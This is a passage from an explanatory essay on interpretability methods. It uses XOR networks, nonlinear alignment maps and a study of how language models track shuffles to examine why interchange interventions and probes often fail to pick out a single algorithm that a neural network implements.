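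Page (2006) argued in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* that brain scans might not help test cognitive theories, because those theories often make no necessary predictions about brain activity. For example, a theory that holds only that readers work from left to right does not imply that any particular region will be active, so a scan cannot count against it.

### From brains to networks

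Page's objection still applies even with full access to a network's activations, because an algorithm such as "add x and y, then add z" is not defined in terms of neurons. To predict anything about activations, a researcher has to supply a mapping that specifies where in the network each intermediate value is and which activations count as which value. This restores some of the freedom Anderson described, because an algorithm that fails under one mapping may succeed under another.

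Researchers usually use an interchange intervention to test an algorithm together with its mapping. They set one variable to the value it has on a different input, in both the algorithm and the network, and check whether the two outputs still match. The earlier swap in the network that adds three numbers, which should have turned 1 + 2 + 3 into 9 + 3, is an example.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. If it is 100% for every variable, the algorithm and the network are causally aligned under that mapping. But alignment identifies the network's algorithm only if the other possible algorithms fail the same test.

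### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough for an exhaustive check of the possibilities. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, and the question was which of them the network used.

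The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and then for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation that fitted its activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and testing them against the network with interchange interventions. Both algorithms aligned perfectly with the network, through 159 different mappings in total.

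The interpretations counted in these totals differ in several ways, some of them minor. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network. This circuit has two hidden layers of two neurons each, here labelled P, Q, R and S, and an output neuron. The table shows the values that the first two interpretations assign to these five neurons.

| Inputs | P: not both | Q: neither | R: if P then Q | S: P or Q | Output |
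|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two interpretations differ only in what the output neuron computes, which is "not R" in one and "S and not R" in the other. These operations give different answers only when R and S are both 0, and no input produces that combination. Recording the activations therefore cannot show which interpretation is correct.

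An interchange intervention could test whether the neuron computes "not R" or "S and not R". If a researcher runs the circuit on 1, 1 and overwrites R with its activation from 0, 1, then R and S are both 0. The output should be 1 if the neuron computes "not R" and 0 if it computes "S and not R". The search for interpretations didn't include this kind of test, which would probably have eliminated some of them.

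The search that started from algorithms did use interventions, and several algorithms still passed. In the network from the table, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR aligned perfectly. Two of them were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)". They use the same neurons but reverse every intermediate value, so a neuron that means "not both" in one formula means "both" in the other. They seem closer to two descriptions of one procedure than to two algorithms. The other two formulas are a similar pair that work out XOR and then add a redundant check that at least one input is 1.

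The totals therefore exaggerate how many different procedures fit, and the true number depends on how finely one distinguishes algorithms, as in the dispute over the clock and pizza algorithms. But reversing values doesn't explain all the ambiguity. Even for "not both, and at least one", the value of "at least one" could be in either of two neurons, and each location passed every test.

The number of explanations also grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logical operations at once, but the decline stopped at about four. A network that has to do more with the same neurons may allow fewer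 alternative explanations.

All these networks are tiny, so language models might not have the same problem. The researchers trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

### When the mapping does the work

The mappings in the XOR study assigned each variable to particular neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines the effect of allowing more flexible mappings. An alignment map is a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. To intervene, a researcher applies the map, swaps the relevant numbers and converts the result back into activations.

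The paper proves that if alignment maps can be as complicated as one likes, some map will align any algorithm for a task with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
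- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly weak. The researchers prove, for example, that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one if numbers are not rounded. They acknowledge that the third can fail because some language models may be unable to output certain tokens, but they consider this rare in practice.

The proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm's variables. Each input produces distinctive activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and calculate any variable. After a swap, the numbers may form a combination that no input produces. The map can then translate that combination into any unused activations that lead to the desired answer. In the adding example, the map passes the test if it produces activations that make the network output 12, even if the network never computed x + y.

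The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and training might not find it. The researchers therefore trained maps for Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records which of the two people is giving. With nonlinear maps, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it applies only to networks that solve the task.

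A result found with simpler maps also disappeared when the maps were more flexible. A small three-layer network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or neither did, and no otherwise. With linear maps, an algorithm that checks each pair separately aligned well with the earlier layers and much worse with the third. This seemed to show where the network kept the results of the two checks. With nonlinear maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in every layer.

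One algorithm, which copies the first item and does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with all the maps. The researchers attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps. When they trained a map on 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it reached more than 99% accuracy on those examples, presumably by memorising them. An algorithm can therefore fail because the map is too weak, just as probing can fail because the probe is too weak.

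### Ways to narrow the choice

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the theorem. In the largest Pythia model the researchers tested, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after training, roughly in step with the model's own performance. But the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant information linearly. The researchers are inclined to think the language model does so here, but say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps had learned part of the task.

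Strictly limiting the mappings also does not guarantee a single answer. The XOR study used mappings simpler than linear maps, assigning variables to individual neurons, and still found many explanations. Restricting the mappings can prevent them from introducing an algorithm that the network does not contain, but it is not enough to distinguish between algorithms that both fit under the restriction.

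Another response is to require the maps to work on new inputs. The Pythia study repeated its experiment, training the maps on one set of names and testing them on another. The maps for the random network failed, while nonlinear maps for the trained network still aligned perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well. So the earlier perfect scores on random networks had depended on testing the maps with names used in training.

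This is probably the most useful restriction. Like a comparison with an untrained network, it helps show whether training produced the result. However, the experiment tested only one algorithm on the trained network, so it does not show that a rival would have failed. The requirement also helps little with XOR, which has only four possible inputs.

Preferring simpler accounts requires a way to measure simplicity. For the output neuron in the table, "not R" is simpler than "S and not R", but that is no reason to expect the intervention to support it over the other. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* finds that choosing the circuit with the fewest components does not single out one explanation either. Its researchers doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account.

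Researchers using alignment maps have to consider the simplicity of both the algorithm and the map. They might have to choose between a simple map with 90% accuracy and a complicated one with 100%, and there is no agreed way to weigh accuracy against complexity. Comparisons between networks are easier. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for perfect alignment, which suggests that training made the variable easier to find but does not rule out other algorithms.

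Some researchers reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique, only useful for predicting and controlling a network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If two accounts of a network predict the same result for every possible intervention, someone who only wants to control the network has no reason to choose between them.

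This reply is reasonable up to a point, but two accounts that agree about every intervention tried so far may disagree about others. "Not R" and "S and not R" predict the same output for every input, but someone who wanted to control the circuit by changing R would still need to know which was correct. The reply also addresses whether an account is useful, which is a separate question from whether the network follows the steps it describes.

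A stricter standard would require an explanation to cover the parts of the network outside the circuit it describes. A circuit that computes XOR on its own may contribute little when the rest of the network is running, and the search for circuits did not check this. If 85 circuits can each compute XOR alone, not all of them can be necessary, and an explanation should cover what the others are doing. The XOR researchers also suggest combining several kinds of evidence, so that an explanation has to pass tests with different weaknesses.

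### Two ways to keep track of shuffles

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) combined several kinds of evidence to compare specific rival algorithms. They trained language models to track three or five objects through a series of shuffles and output their arrangement after each shuffle. The data were a million sequences of 100 shuffles, and most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small model already trained to predict text.

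Li, Guo and Andreas found that the models fell into two groups. They found no evidence of the most obvious procedure, which is to apply one more shuffle in each layer, or of a fully parallel procedure, which would finish within a fixed number of layers regardless of the length of the sequence.

Models in one group appeared to use an associative procedure, which combines neighbouring shuffles and then combines the results. Applying shuffles a, b, c and d in order has the same effect as applying ab and then cd, so a network can work out ab and cd at the same time and combine them in the next layer. The number of shuffles it can combine doubles with each layer, so seven layers are enough for 128.

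The other group appeared to work out parity first. Any shuffle can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Starting from ABC, an even number of swaps can lead only to ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number only to BAC, ACB or CBA. To find the parity of a whole sequence, the network only has to check whether it contains an even or odd number of odd shuffles. This eliminates half the possible arrangements within a few layers. The network then identifies the correct one among the rest by something like the associative procedure.

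Both procedures give the right arrangement, so the researchers worked out how the two should differ inside the network. They trained linear probes to read the arrangement and its parity at every layer. In a form of patching, they also changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer for the first part of the sequence. If information about the first shuffle has already moved beyond that part, restoring those activations will not bring back the original answer.

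| Measurement | Associative procedure | Parity first |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the arrangement | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth | Accuracy rises exponentially with depth |
| Probe for parity | Accuracy rises no faster than for the arrangement, if at all | Accuracy reaches 100% after a few layers |
| Patching an opening stretch | The stretch needed grows exponentially with depth | There is also a region where patching restores everything except parity |

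The last prediction follows because the parity calculation finishes before the other one. Once the network has passed the parity to the final position, restoring earlier positions can no longer correct the parity, but it can still correct the rest of the answer.

The models matched these predictions, and probing and patching always classified a given model the same way. In the parity-first models, linear probes could decode parity from fairly early layers, and patching in the middle region produced answers with the wrong parity. In the associative models, linear probes could decode parity only at the last layer or not at all.

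The probe results depend partly on the choice of a linear probe. The arrangement determines its parity, so a more powerful probe could have recovered parity from the later layers of the associative models too. The patching results do not have this weakness because patching uses no probe.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In their early layers, the parity-first models had attention heads that attended to odd shuffles, which a network must do to count them. The associative models had no such heads. The parity-first models could also still get the parity right on sequences too long for them to get the arrangement right. In the associative models, accuracy on both broke down at the same length, and these models generally handled longer sequences than the parity-first models did.

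The two groups also learned differently. Parity-first models learned parity for the full length of the training sequences before they learned the arrangements, while associative models improved at both together. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which group a model ended up in. First training a model to predict parity pushed it towards the parity-first procedure, even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise usually learned the associative one.

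Earlier research had suggested the sequential, parallel and associative procedures, but Li, Guo and Andreas knew of no earlier proposal for the parity-first procedure. They may have formulated it partly in response to their results, which would make its fit to the probing and patching data weaker evidence for it. The attention heads and the effects of sequence length are therefore useful further checks.

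### Choosing between named rivals

Li, Guo and Andreas describe their predictions as necessary but not sufficient conditions for each procedure. A model that lacks the predicted pattern is not using the procedure, but a model that has it might be using another procedure that produces the same pattern. For example, patching shows how far information about the first shuffle has travelled by each layer, but not how the network combines two shuffles. The researchers deliberately leave this step vague for the parity-first models. The information these models store alongside parity seems to vary in form between training runs, and the researchers suspect that the models compute it by a brittle method that may rely on memorisation.

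Choosing between two named procedures is much easier than excluding every alternative. A researcher can choose using one reliable measurement for which the procedures predict different results, such as how early a linear probe can read parity. Both predictions concern the same kind of probe, so a researcher cannot defend either account by switching to a more flexible mapping. Showing that a network uses only the associative procedure would require excluding every other procedure that spreads information at the same rate, including those nobody has thought of.

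When the question is narrowed to two rival procedures, both may be wrong. The measurement might favour one only because it resembles the true procedure in the respect measured. A failed prediction is therefore more informative than a successful one, because it counts against a procedure whatever the alternatives are, provided the test could have detected that procedure. In the XOR circuit, the swap that sets R and S to 0 would refute one of the two interpretations "not R" and "S and not R", but many other interpretations of the circuit would survive.
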